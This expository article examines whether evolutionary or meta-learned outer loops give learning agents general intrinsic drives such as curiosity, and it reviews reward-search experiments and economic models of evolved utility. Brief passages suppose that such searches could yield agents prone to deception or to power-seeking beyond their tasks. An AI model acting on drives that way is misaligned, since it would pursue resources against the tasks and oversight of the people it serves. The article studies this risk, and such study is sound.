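# Whether evolutionary search over learning agents selects general drives such as curiosity and empowerment

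## Outer loops, learners and drives

Evolutionary search over learning agents is a group of machine-learning methods modeled on natural selection. A slow search generates many agents, each agent learns from its own experience, and the search keeps and varies the agents that end up with the best scores. Natural selection has left many animals with appetites for things other than food, sex and safety. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues cite evidence from psychology that rats will cross an electrified grid to explore an unfamiliar space and monkeys will press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. An artificial search might likewise leave its agents with appetites for novelty, information, control or resources. Whether it tends to do so matters for AI safety as well as for engineering, because agents with such appetites might satisfy them at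 the expense of the tasks people give them.

### The two loops

The same paper illustrates the whole arrangement with a small simulated world. An agent moves around a six-by-six grid with some internal walls and a box in each of two corners. Each closed box contains food. When the agent opens a box, it has one time step to eat before the food escapes. The open box then closes at random, after ten steps on average. The agent starts without knowing where the boxes are or what opening them does, and it learns by trial and error for 10,000 steps.

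Those 10,000 steps are the agent's lifetime, and the learning it does in them is the inner loop. The outer loop runs across lifetimes. It generates a design for an agent and runs agents of that design in many such worlds, with the boxes in different corners. An agent's fitness is the number of meals it eats in its lifetime, and the outer loop keeps the designs with high average fitness.

The boxes stay put within a lifetime but change corners between lifetimes, so only the inner loop can learn the way to them. Food comes from opening boxes in every world, so the outer loop can build in a liking for opening them. Singh and colleagues predicted this division of labour between the loops and found it in their simulations. It is also the reason to suspect that an outer loop produces general tendencies, because anything that helps in every world it tries is a candidate for building in.

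Reinforcement learning is the usual model of the inner loop. At each time step the agent observes the state of its world, s, takes an action, a, and receives a numerical reward, r, from a rule called the reward function. The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks actions in each state. Learning changes the policy to raise the agent's expected total reward, normally the sum of γᵗrₜ over future steps t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

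Reward can differ from fitness. In the box world, the obvious reward function gives one unit per meal, which nearly matches fitness, except that the agent discounts later meals and the outer loop does not. Another reward function might also give a little for opening a box, whether or not the agent eats. Singh and colleagues call this second kind of reward intrinsic because it is attached to behaviour only distantly related to fitness. As Singh, Lewis and Barto point out in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, the reinforcement learning framework does not specify the source or nature of rewards. An outer loop provides one source, namely whatever raised fitness in the past.

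In most applications, an engineer writes the reward function. A curious agent is curious because the engineer added a curiosity term and chose its weight, which the engineer could also set to zero. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, proposed handing this work to an outer loop. An "AI-generating algorithm", as he uses the term, learns how to produce general AI, replacing a team that designs the parts by hand and then tries to fit them together. It automates the search for, or generation of, neural network architectures, learning algorithms, and the environments in which agents learn. Clune lists dozens of components that researchers now design by hand and that such a system would have to discover, including exploration through intrinsic motivation. The outer loop can use gradient-based methods instead of an evolutionary algorithm, and Clune objects to calling the approach evolutionary.

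The proposal turns a theoretical question into a practical one, because whether the agents are curious or acquisitive would depend on whether such agents scored better, not on anyone's decision. Clune himself warns that the resulting AI is less likely to share human values, and that an outer loop based on ruthless competition could produce agents with human vices such as jealousy and deception. He argues this by analogy with evolution on Earth, but the analogy does not explain how a useful tendency would end up inside an agent.

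### Where a tendency can be stored

Suppose the agents that survive selection in the box world all spend a lot of time opening boxes. This behaviour could have at least three causes, and an observer who sees only the behaviour cannot tell them apart.

An agent's tendency to open boxes may come from its reward function. Opening a box is then rewarding in itself, and the agent learns in each new world which movements open boxes. If someone moves the boxes, the agent learns a new route because opening them still yields reward.

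It may instead be part of the policy, with no reward for opening boxes anywhere in the system. Clune describes methods in which the outer loop sets the connection weights of a recurrent neural network (one that carries information forward from step to step). The weights then stay fixed for the agent's lifetime, so all learning during that lifetime happens through changes in the network's activity. On simple tasks, such networks have learned to explore, to exploit what they find, and to balance the two. Their exploration is part of a procedure that the outer loop encoded in the weights.

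The agent may instead represent a goal, such as "both boxes open", and choose actions that lead to it. One way to build this is a goal-conditioned policy, which Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, write as π(a|s,g). The goal g is an extra input, so the same agent behaves differently when g changes. An agent with a model of its world can also plan a route to g that it has never tried. From outside, it is hard to distinguish an agent that represents a goal from one with a plain policy. Clune notes that some of the recurrent networks pass tests meant to detect planning, but that the tests are imperfect.

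Where a drive is stored affects how an agent behaves when conditions change. A fixed habit of opening boxes may fail when the latch works differently, whereas an agent that plans towards open boxes can look for another way in and plan around obstacles. The planned-for goal is therefore the most serious case for questions about power-seeking. A reward function has no further effect once learning stops, except through the policy or goals it has already shaped.

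### Drives and strategies

A drive is a built-in tendency to seek something for its own sake. A strategy is behaviour that an agent adopts because it serves some other goal. One agent might open boxes because opening them is rewarding in itself, and another because it has learned that opening them leads to food. While the boxes hold food, the two agents may be indistinguishable.

Removing the food for good and letting both agents go on learning will distinguish the strategy from the drive. Opening boxes will then no longer increase fitness or earn reward from the task. The agent with the strategy will gradually stop opening them, while the agent with the drive will continue because it still receives its intrinsic reward.

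Psychologists applied the same reasoning to animals in the mid-twentieth century. Clark Hull's influential theory traced all motivation to primary needs such as hunger, or to stimuli that animals had come to associate with those needs. Singh and colleagues summarise why most psychologists came to reject this as an account of exploration. A stimulus that an animal has learned to associate with food stops motivating it unless food keeps following, whereas the opportunity to explore keeps motivating it without any such pairing. Children also begin to explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that exploring leads to anything. Exploration can still have evolved for excellent reasons, because whether it is a drive depends on what motivates the individual animal, not on what its ancestors gained.

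A strategy can look like a drive if the test is short, because agents take time to learn that a behaviour no longer benefits them. Singh and colleagues discuss one artificial example, "shaping" rewards, which speed up learning without changing which policy is best and lose their influence as learning continues. An agent that cannot adapt at all is a worse problem because it will repeat anything it used to do.

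Baldassarre (2019), in *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning*, contrasts hunger, which goes away after a meal and comes back, with curiosity about a particular thing, which tends to go away for good once the animal has learned it. An agent that loses interest in a familiar box may still have a strong drive to explore, so the experimenter has to offer it a new box to find out.

### Kinds of curiosity

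Curiosity is an umbrella term for several drives that have different formulas and, in some worlds, opposite effects. In artificial agents the usual arrangement is to add an intrinsic reward to the task reward, so that the total is r = r_task + β·r_intrinsic, with β setting how much curiosity counts. The main candidates for r_intrinsic are these:

- A count bonus pays 1/√N(s), where N(s) is the number of times the agent has visited state s. The hundredth visit earns a tenth of what the first did.
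- A recency bonus pays 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took this action in this state. Singh and colleagues used it in one of their searches. Unlike the count bonus it recovers, so places the agent has neglected become attractive again.
- Prediction error pays ‖s′ − ŝ′‖, the distance between the next state the agent predicted, ŝ′, and the one it observed, s′.
- Learning progress pays e_before − e_after, the amount by which the error on an observation falls once the agent's model of the world has updated on it.
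- Information gain pays D_KL(p(θ|h,s′) ‖ p(θ|h)). Here θ stands for the unknown rules of the world and h for everything the agent has seen so far, and the expression measures how far the new observation shifts the agent's beliefs about θ.

Empowerment, the most information that an agent's actions can send to its own future observations, measures control and belongs to a separate family.

A screen of random noise shows how far apart these quantities can lie. Each frame of static is unpredictable, so prediction error stays high however long the agent watches, and yet the agent learns nothing. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, prove an identity that makes the point exactly. If surprise is −log p(s′), the improbability of an observation under the agent's own predictions, then for an ideal Bayesian learner

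expected surprise = information gain + irreducible noise.

Suppose each of a screen's 1,000 pixels is randomly black or white in every frame. An agent that already knows the pixels are random receives 1,000 bits of surprise per frame but no information gain. If the screen instead shows a fixed picture that could be either of two equally likely versions, the first look brings one bit each of surprise and information gain, and later looks bring neither. An agent that seeks surprise will therefore choose the random screen over the picture.

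Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, compared curiosity rewards in a 30-by-30 grid. Each cell in one half showed a fixed pattern of 200 binary pixels, and each cell in the other half showed a new random pattern on every visit. After 35,000 steps, they measured how well each agent's model predicted the learnable half. Guessing 0.5 for every pixel would give an error of about 7.07. The agent that sought prediction error finished at 7.11, after spending almost all its time in the random half. The agent with a count bonus finished at 5.59, and the one rewarded for one-step learning progress finished at 2.94. Bhaskara and Wang's own method, which subtracts an estimate of the error that learning cannot remove, reached 1.86.

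An agent that moved at random reached 2.35, which beat learning progress, partly because the grid has no obstacles and a random walk covers it well. But the result also shows that a sound definition of curiosity can perform poorly when the agent has to estimate it from single noisy observations. How the agent represents the world also matters. Another method, which rewards novelty using a network that learns to recognise familiar inputs, scored 2.22 when the input was the agent's position and 6.84 when it was the pixels, because every frame of static is a new set of pixels.

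One natural remedy is to have the agent ignore whatever its actions do not affect, but this fails in some of the test worlds in *CIG* (2026), a paper on exploration. In these worlds the agent has an action that refreshes the noise, so it controls when a new pattern appears but not which one. Rewarding information gain can also fail, depending on what the information is about. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) gives the example of a fair die. An agent rewarded for information about the rules of the world gets nothing from throwing a die it knows to be fair, but one rewarded for information about the world's current state gets ln 6, or about 1.8 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), from every throw and can go on throwing for ever. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) describes robust exploration near such distractions as an open problem and proposes a version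 of learning progress as a solution.

The kind of curiosity an outer loop would favour should depend on the worlds in which it tests its agents. Prediction error takes little computation and works well as a curiosity signal where nothing is random. In very noisy worlds, though, agents that seek prediction error will keep watching the noise instead of finding food, so selection should remove them.

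### Four claims

The suggestion that an outer loop builds general drives into its agents, and that these drives are dangerous, combines four claims, each of which could be true even if the next is false.

1. The outer loop favours the behaviour. Agents that explore, gather information or keep their options open must achieve higher fitness than agents that do not, in the worlds where selection takes place.

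2. It stores the behaviour as a drive. Higher fitness alone does not establish this, because an agent that explores only when exploring helps may do just as well or better. The evidence has to come from the persistence test, or from finding the tendency in the agent's reward function.

3. The drive is general. A built-in reward for opening boxes is a drive, but it is worth nothing in a world without boxes. A reward for visiting neglected places might carry over to worlds that the outer loop never tried. Singh and colleagues argue that rewards lie on a continuum, from those closely tied to fitness to those only distantly related to it, and generality probably comes in degrees too.

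4. The drive leads to power-seeking, meaning that the agent acts to gain or keep resources, options or influence beyond what its task calls for. A drive for information could be satisfied by looking around, or it could lead an agent to take over equipment for its experiments. An agent with no such drive might also seek power, purely as a strategy for some other goal, so power-seeking on its own is not evidence that an outer loop has built in a drive.

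## Why selection for fitness can favour rewards other than fitness

An outer loop could give its agents fitness as their reward, and any other reward function trains them to pursue something the outer loop does not score. Selection can still favour another reward because a learner short of time, foresight or information may achieve higher fitness with it. Computer scientists and economists have arrived at much the same explanation.

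### The optimal reward function

Singh and colleagues state the question as an optimisation problem. Let R_A be the set of reward functions that an agent A is able to use. The outer loop picks one of them, r, and draws an environment E from a probability distribution P. The agent spends its lifetime in E, learning from r, and this produces a history h, the full record of its observations and actions. A fitness function F converts the history into a number. The optimal reward function is the one with the highest expected fitness:

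r*_A = arg max_{r ∈ R_A} 𝔼_{E ∼ P} 𝔼_{h ∼ ⟨A(r), E⟩} [F(h)]

Here ⟨A(r), E⟩ stands for agent A learning from r in environment E. The inner expectation averages over chance events within a lifetime, and the outer one averages over environments. During its lifetime, the agent works only to increase r. Afterwards, the outer loop uses F to compare reward functions. The optimal reward function therefore depends on the agent, its lifetime and the mix of environments.

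Singh and colleagues require R_A to include a fitness-based reward function, r_F, whose total over a lifetime equals the agent's fitness. Because r*_A is the best member of R_A, it cannot do worse than r_F.

This guarantee is close to a tautology, and it is weaker than it seems. It allows the optimal reward function to tie with r_F, in which case selection would not favour moving away from rewarding fitness. It covers only the average over P, so the optimal reward function may do worse than r_F in most environments and compensate in a few. It also applies only to the true optimum, whereas a real search tries a finite number of reward functions in a finite number of environments and may select one that did well by chance. Singh and colleagues used an approximate search themselves, and they note that their argument requires only that some reward functions have an advantage over others. The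 guarantee also doesn't specify what r*_A rewards, which could be novelty in general or something that helps only in the environments used in the search.

The requirement that R_A include r_F is also doubtful for animals. *Fitness maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk* argues that no organism can use fitness itself to make decisions, because fitness plays out over a longer period than the organism's life. If so, animals must learn from signals that arrive within their lifetimes, whether or not a fitness-based reward would have worked better. An artificial agent can usually receive its score as reward, so the comparison with r_F does apply to it.

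### An untried box

Suppose, for example, that an agent has ten turns and its fitness is the total payment it receives. On each turn it can take a safe payment of 1 or open a box. In a quarter of lifetimes the box pays 3 every time the agent opens it, and in the rest it always pays nothing. Opening the box once therefore shows the agent what it will pay for the rest of that lifetime.

The first learner's reward is the payment itself, and it always picks the option with the higher average payoff, given what it has seen so far. Across lifetimes the untried box averages 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, which is less than 1, so the learner never opens it and earns 10. Its estimate of the box is correct, but it values each turn on its own and ignores that what it finds out now could be useful later.

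Now add a small bonus, say 0.3, for trying the box the first time. The box is worth 0.75 + 0.3 = 1.05 to the learner on the first turn, so it opens it. If the box pays, the learner goes on opening it for all ten turns and earns 30. If not, it has lost one turn and earns 9 from the other nine. Leaving out the bonus, which does not count towards fitness, the expected total is

0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 9 = 7.5 + 6.75 = 14.25.

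An outer loop that compares the two reward functions would select the one with the bonus, even though the agent with the bonus does slightly worse in three lifetimes out of four.

Whether the bonus helps depends on the length of the lifetime, how often the box is good, and the size and form of the bonus. In a lifetime of one turn, an agent with the bonus averages 0.75, against 1 without it, because it has no later turns in which to use what it learned. With two turns, it averages 2.25 against 2. Over ten turns, the bonus helps as long as more than one lifetime in 21 has a good box. But if the bonus is greater than 1 and never fades, the agent prefers even a box that it knows is empty. It then opens the box on every turn and averages 7.5, which is worse than having no bonus.

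A perfect planner earns the same 14.25 without needing a bonus. It works out in advance that opening the box once sacrifices little and may improve nine later turns, so it opens the box. For this agent r_F is already optimal. In the terms of the previous section, the planner explores as a strategy, while the other agent has a built-in reward for trying something new. A third agent could do neither and inherit the rule "open the box first, then take whichever option paid more", which would also earn it 14.25. Selection in this world favours opening the box, but all three designs are equally fit, so which one the outer loop finds depends on the kinds of agent it can build and how easily it can build them.

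### What the reward can store

The untried box is an example of the division of labour between reward and learning that Singh and colleagues predicted. A reward for trying boxes can reflect the chance that a box contains something useful, because that chance is the same in every lifetime. Whether a particular box does changes from one lifetime to the next, so the agent has to learn this for itself.

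Every environment in the search contains the same agent with the same weaknesses, so the reward function can make up for them. In the box example, the bonus makes up for a lack of foresight. The agent also carries its memory into every environment, which Singh and colleagues suggest is why the standard examples of intrinsic reward, such as novelty and surprise, so often depend on the agent's internal state. In their foraging experiment, a reward based on the agent's record of its recent actions far outperformed a reward for meals alone.

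The constancy of the agent is the best theoretical reason to expect general drives, but the equation does not favour generality. One reward function might give a bonus for the first opening of a box, and another for the first try of anything. Where boxes are the only untried things, both earn 14.25, so the search does not favour either. Suppose the agent also finds levers, each of which yields the same amount throughout a lifetime, as the box does. The wider bonus would then help with levers as well. But if each lever yields 3 at random on a quarter of pulls, trying one loses 0.25 on average and reveals nothing about the next pull, so the narrower bonus would do better. How general a drive becomes depends on how many kinds of novelty were worth investigating in the worlds the outer loop used.

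Rewarding behaviour that helps an agent reach a goal, rather than only the goal itself, goes against standard advice. In their textbook on reinforcement learning, Sutton and Barto tell designers to use reward to specify what they want achieved, not how to achieve it. Singh and colleagues think this advice is still sound for people who write rewards by hand, because agents often learn to collect rewards for subgoals without ever reaching the goal. But they argue that an extensive search can find helpful rewards that a designer would be unlikely to guess.

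### Why shaping rewards are not enough

A designer might hope to get the benefit of a bonus without changing what the agent is ultimately trying to do. Badly chosen bonuses do change it. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recalls an agent that was learning to ride a bicycle and rode in circles to collect its extra reward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. It assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and for every move from s to s′ it pays

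γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the agent's discount factor. With γ = 1, an agent that returns to where it started has gained nothing from the trip, so riding in circles is pointless.

The general proof follows from adding up the payments. After T steps, their discounted sum is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), because the terms in between cancel. If the potentials are bounded and γ is less than 1, the first term shrinks towards zero as T grows. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent began. Every policy therefore gains or loses the same amount, so the best policy is still the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policy without further assumptions about the environment.

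The learner in the box example has only one state and two actions. Both actions leave it in that state and earn the same shaping reward, (γ − 1)Φ(s), so the comparison between 0.75 and 1 is unaffected and the box stays shut. A designer could avoid this by treating "box untried" and "box tried" as separate states and giving the second a higher potential. The learner would then open the box once, which is sufficient in this world.

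A single push to look in the box is not enough if the world changes. If the lifetime is extended to 20 turns and the box's type is redrawn without warning after turn 10, an agent pushed only at the start expects a total of about 25.3, because it never looks again if it finds the box empty. An agent whose bonus recovers ten turns after its last visit looks again on turn 11 and expects 28.5. Singh and colleagues point out that shaping rewards tend to be of little use in changing environments. Adding one is equivalent to changing the learner's initial estimates of how good each state is, and experience gradually overwrites those estimates.

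Singh and colleagues regard another limitation as more fundamental, which is that preserving the best policy helps only if the agent can find it. An agent may die before it has learned enough, or it may represent the world so poorly that the best plan it can form is a bad one. In the foraging experiment, the agent's model wrongly predicts food where it has eaten before, and an agent rewarded only for meals gets stuck. Shaping would leave the same bad plan ranked first. To help such an agent throughout its life, the extra reward has to change which behaviour the agent judges best, and that change can persist after the behaviour has stopped raising fitness.

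Shaping is still useful when the learner would eventually reach a good policy anyway, because it can speed up learning. An outer loop might well select shaping rewards for this reason, but agents with enough time to learn would not end up with a lasting drive.

### Evolved utility in economics

Economists ask why people want food, sex and comfort for their own sake if natural selection favours only what increases the number of descendants. They use "utility" to mean what an individual acts to maximise, which corresponds to reward here.

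*Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) explains such wants as corrections for mistaken beliefs, a view that Singh and colleagues cite as related to their own. In its model, an individual has one chance to accept or reject an option, such as food that is risky to obtain. The individual survives to reproduce with probability p if it accepts and q if it rejects. Both probabilities vary between situations, and the individual has only a noisy signal of each, which it turns into an estimate using the same rule for both. Let δ be the estimated advantage of accepting and Δ = p − q the true advantage. Surviving to reproduce gives 1 unit of utility, and accepting adds y units regardless of the outcome. The individual therefore accepts when y + δ > 0, and natural selection adjusts y.

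An individual with y = 0 cares about success alone. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that the fittest value of y satisfies

𝔼[Δ | δ = −y] = 0.

When the individual is exactly undecided, the two choices should be equally good on average. So y = 0 is best only if the options are in fact equally good on average when the individual estimates no difference between them.

In one of the paper's examples, p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the individual observes it exactly. The other probability, q, is always 1/3, but the individual's signal about it is pure noise between 0 and 1. When the two options look equally good, accepting is better by 1/6 on average. The fittest taste for accepting, y, is 1/3, which raises the chance of success from 50% to about 52.5%. An individual that knew q would reach 55.6%, so the taste for accepting recovers a little under half of the loss caused by the bad information.

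The size of y depends on the error individuals make in close cases, not on how valuable the act is. An extremely valuable act needs no utility of its own if individuals already understand its consequences. Samuelson and Swinkels also show that, for a given average estimate, y grows as the individual's information gets less reliable. They give the example of blinking. People can put it off for only a few seconds, and they are unlikely to get good evidence that they should stop blinking. But y can also be negative. In another of their examples, selection attaches a penalty to accepting even though both signals are right on average. If the option is something unfamiliar, the theorem can therefore imply an inborn wariness of new things as easily as an inborn curiosity about them.

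The argument assumes that the individual must process every signal by the same rule. Samuelson and Swinkels acknowledge that if selection could fit a separate rule to each kind of signal, utility for success alone would be optimal. They defend the assumption by comparing two tasks. Mutations can easily make carrots taste slightly better, and selection will keep the change if it helps. Building in knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on health and birth would take trial and error in a vastly larger space. This defence is plausible for genes, but it less clearly applies to an outer loop that sets all the connection weights of a neural network, since such a search can adjust what the agent expects as well as what it likes.

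Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, assumes that individuals lack information, not that they process it badly. An individual repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown payoffs. Each choice yields some amount of consumption, which produces offspring at a certain rate. Robson shows that individuals whose utility function reflects this rate can adapt quickly to any pair of options, using a simple rule of thumb that involves no beliefs about probabilities. Conversely, any rule that is optimal for every pair of options must behave as if it contained this utility function.

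Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, argues that individuals have too few offspring to learn which options are best by counting offspring instead of judging by consumption. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, give a numerical example. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one otherwise, for an average of 5/3. Option B reverses the probabilities and averages 4/3. An individual that tries each option once, commits to whichever produced more and tosses a coin after a tie will choose B a third of the time. Its committed choice then yields about 1.56 offspring on average, compared with about 1.67 for an individual born with a preference for A. If only the committed choices count, individuals born with the preference double in number relative to the learners in about ten generations. In effect, the inherited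 preference draws on the ancestors' much larger sample.

This argument requires the link between consumption and offspring to stay stable for many generations while local payoffs change. If the link changes, the inherited preference leads to bad choices. The argument also weakens when the agent can observe its fitness often, because a program that sees its score after every move needs no substitute for it. Robson's individuals try both options because they follow a rule of thumb, while their utility depends only on what they consume, so his model explains a taste for food better than a taste for novelty.

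A later model, in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (Rayo and Robson, 2012), comes closer to the split between reward and learning. Natural selection responds to a signal s about lasting features of the world, such as the value of fatty food, while the individual observes a signal t about local conditions, such as where the prey is. An individual that knew both could maximise offspring. When it knows only t, the fittest utility function is generally offspring plus a separate term for the action itself. In the simplest case, the individual chooses a number x, and fitness falls with the squared distance between x and an unknown target. Both signals are noisy readings of the target. The extra term is then −w(x − s)², where w is the precision of s divided by the precision of t. If s, the signal from ancestral experience, is three times as precise as t, then w is 3 and the individual chooses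 an x three quarters of the way from t to s. If the individual's own information is perfect, w is zero and the extra term disappears.

On this account, drives should be strong where inherited experience is good and lifetime evidence is poor. But Rayo and Robson concede that utility is not the only way to combine the two. Selection could instead give individuals the ancestral knowledge directly, or hard-wire the best action for every local condition. They consider both unrealistic for humans, but they call their argument against hard-wired actions speculative and allow that the use of utility may be a historical accident. They also start from the fact that humans have utility functions, and an engineer cannot assume that the agents a search produces will have them.

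Vromen argues in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis* that Robson overlooks ideas from other evolutionary work, such as research on specialised psychological mechanisms and quick rules of thumb, and that taking them into account changes how we understand human behaviour. An animal with enough specialised mechanisms might need few general drives.

All these models also treat selection as the maximisation of one fixed quantity. In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2026) dispute that evolution works this way. Organisms often need only to be good enough to survive and reproduce, and they can escape competition by moving into new niches. Some artificial searches similarly keep every agent that passes a minimum standard. Selecting by a minimum standard can reverse the result of the box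 example. If survival takes a total of at least 10, the agent without a bonus always survives. The agent with the bonus has an average total over 40% higher, but it gets only 9 when the box is empty, so it dies in three lifetimes out of four.

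## Experiments that search over reward functions

Several researchers have run the kind of search that the theory describes. They fixed a learning agent, used an outer loop to search a set of reward functions, and examined what the winning functions rewarded. They could read the drive directly from the reward function, so they did not have to distinguish it from a strategy by behaviour alone. But a search can only find drives that its reward functions can express, and the researchers chose both the reward functions and the worlds.

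### Boxes that stay empty for half a lifetime

Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 reward functions in the box world. Each lifetime placed the two boxes in two of the four corners, using one of the six possible layouts at random. The reward could depend only on whether the agent had just eaten and on whether each box was closed, open or half-open. A box is half-open only for the single step in which the agent can eat. The agent used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward from each action in each state and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Singh and colleagues scored each reward function by the highest average fitness it achieved with any of several combinations of learning rate and exploration rate, so that no reward function lost merely because the learner's settings suited another.

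In one condition, closed boxes held food throughout a lifetime of 10,000 steps. In the other, the lifetime was 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half. An agent could not gain fitness during that half, but if it learned to open the boxes then, it would be ready to get the food when it appeared.

The best reward functions in the two conditions had these values:

| State of the agent and boxes | Food always present | Food only in second half |
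|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Just ate, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one box open | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

A box is half-open only just after the agent opens it, so rewarding that state rewards opening boxes. When food was always present, opening a box earned 0.1 or 0.2. In the other condition it earned −0.01, which is better than the −0.05 that a hungry agent receives at all other times, so opening boxes is the best thing the agent can do until the food appears.

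The best reward function also encourages agents to move between the boxes. Every meal adds one to fitness, but when food is always present, a meal earns a reward of 0.7 if the other box is open and only 0.3 if it is closed. Agents with this reward function ran back and forth and ate from both boxes, while agents with the best fitness-based reward function mostly waited beside one box until it closed. Running back and forth is better because the trip takes fewer than ten steps on average and a box takes ten steps to close. Singh and colleagues chose the closing rate to give this strategy the advantage.

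In the second condition, opening boxes passes a strict version of the persistence test. The agents kept opening boxes for 10,000 steps even though this led to no food, and they had never eaten, so they could not have learned to associate boxes with food. The outer loop had therefore selected a drive and also limited that drive's strength. Agents with some other reward functions kept both boxes open more of the time, but they had lower fitness because they did not stop to eat.

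The drive is narrow, though, because it refers only to boxes. The candidate reward functions included no term for novelty or information, so this search could not have found general curiosity even if it would have worked better.

### Exploring out of dissatisfaction

A reward function can also produce exploration without rewarding it directly. In the box experiment, the best fitness-based reward functions gave 0.5 or 0.7 after a meal and a small penalty, −0.005 or −0.01, for every hungry step. Agents that received zero when hungry did much worse. Singh and colleagues attribute this to Q-learning starting with all its estimates close to zero. When a step north leads to nothing, a penalty of −0.01 pulls the estimate for north below zero, so the other three directions look better. The agent therefore tries whatever it has not yet tried.

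This is not a drive towards novelty, because subtracting the same amount from the reward at every step leaves the best policy unchanged, and the exploration fades once the estimates have settled.

*Exploration Through Introspection* (Petrowski and Gašić, 2026) reports a much larger search that found the same device in another form. It tested 312,130 reward functions in each of two worlds, both seven-by-seven grids with food in one corner. In one world, the agent lived for 2,500 steps and the food stayed in place. In the other, the agent lived for 5,000 steps and the food moved to a different corner every 1,250 steps. Fitness was the number of steps the agent spent at the food. The reward could combine the food, a comparison with what the agent had expected, a comparison with a fixed aspiration level, and a deduction for "pain", the agent's estimate of the probability that it was in a hidden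 pain state.

In the environment where the food moved, the best agent rewarded for food alone had an average fitness of about 1,590. Adding a "normal" pain signal raised this to about 3,100, and a "chronic" one raised it to about 4,140. In the chronic model, the agent's observations are equally likely whether or not it is in pain, so its estimate of the probability that it is in pain stays at about 0.78. The winning chronic reward function therefore amounted to a reward of roughly −0.7 for each step without food and zero for each step with it.

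The gap is probably large because, without penalties, an agent's estimate for the old corner shrinks towards zero after the food has gone but stays above its estimates for places it has not tried. A constant penalty pushes the old corner's estimate below the others. In the world where the food stayed put, there was less to gain. Rewarding food alone gave about 1,860, and the best combination gave about 2,310.

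*The pursuit of happiness* (Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan, 2022) found that rewards based on expectations and comparisons make agents learn faster but leave them less "happy", meaning they receive less of this reward. When agents need to explore, evolutionary search might therefore select permanent dissatisfaction with the present instead of curiosity. The two could produce similar behavior for most of an agent's lifetime.

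### Food the agent cannot see

In the second experiment by Singh and colleagues, the search space did include a general form of curiosity. The world was a three-by-three grid whose rows were dead-end corridors, with a worm at the far end of one of them. The agent could see the worm only from the same square. As soon as the agent ate it, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. Each lifetime lasted 10,000 steps, and fitness was the number of worms eaten.

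The agent learned a model of its world and always took the action that was best according to that model. Its reward was a weighted sum of two terms, one for having just eaten and the other the recency bonus, 1 − 1/c for an action last taken c steps ago. Average fitness over 200 lifetimes was as follows:

| Reward function | Weight on eating | Weight on recency | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
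| None (random actions) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

With the best weights, an action that the agent has not taken for ten steps earns a recency bonus of 0.89, about six times the reward for a worm. Because the bonus recovers while an action goes unused, this agent would keep patrolling the corridors for the rest of its life even if the worms were gone. The outer loop selected a drive that refers to no specific feature of the environment, such as worms or corridors, and could work unchanged in a different world.

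The comparison with the fitness-based reward overstates the drive's benefit. The agent given that reward ate about one worm per lifetime because it relied entirely on a faulty model and never took a random action. An agent that acted entirely at random did more than 50 times better. The recency bonus still improved fitness almost sevenfold over random action.

The drive also partly made up for the agent's lack of memory. By a count of the moves, an agent that remembered which corridors it had checked since its last meal would average about 8.7 steps per worm and could eat roughly 1,150 worms in a lifetime. The bonus gets the agent to about a third of that total by making it avoid what it has done recently, a crude substitute for knowing which corridors cannot contain the worm.

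Singh and colleagues already expected systematic exploration to help in this world, and they supplied a feature that rewards it. Only the ratio of the two weights affects the agent's behaviour, so the search had very little left to find. The result is good evidence that selection will weight a general drive heavily when one is available and the agent badly needs it, but the experiment did not test whether a search would come up with such a drive by itself.

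### Reward functions learned by gradients

Testing candidates one by one is slow, as the survey *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out, and this keeps the number of features small. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) replaced the list of features with a recurrent neural network. At each step the network receives the history of the lifetime so far, including the task rewards, and outputs a single number, which is the only reward the agent learns from. Because the network has a memory, it can in principle compute a count of visits, a recency bonus or a quantity that has no name.

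The outer loop adjusts the network by following a gradient through the agent's learning. Let θ be the parameters of the agent's policy and η those of the reward network. The agent updates its policy by

θ′ = θ + α ∇_θ J_η(θ),

where J_η is the total reward it expects from the network in an episode and α is a step size. A change in η therefore changes θ′, which changes what the agent does next. The outer loop moves η in the direction

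𝔼[G ∇_θ log π_θ(a|s) ∇_η θ],

where G is the task reward the agent collects over the rest of its lifetime. Reading from the right, the last factor measures how the reward network altered the policy, the middle one how that alteration affected the probability of the action taken, and G how well the action turned out. Following this chain through thousands of updates is infeasible, so Zheng and colleagues cut it off after five and trained a second network to estimate the task reward still to come. Every lifetime began with a new, random policy, and only the reward network carried over.

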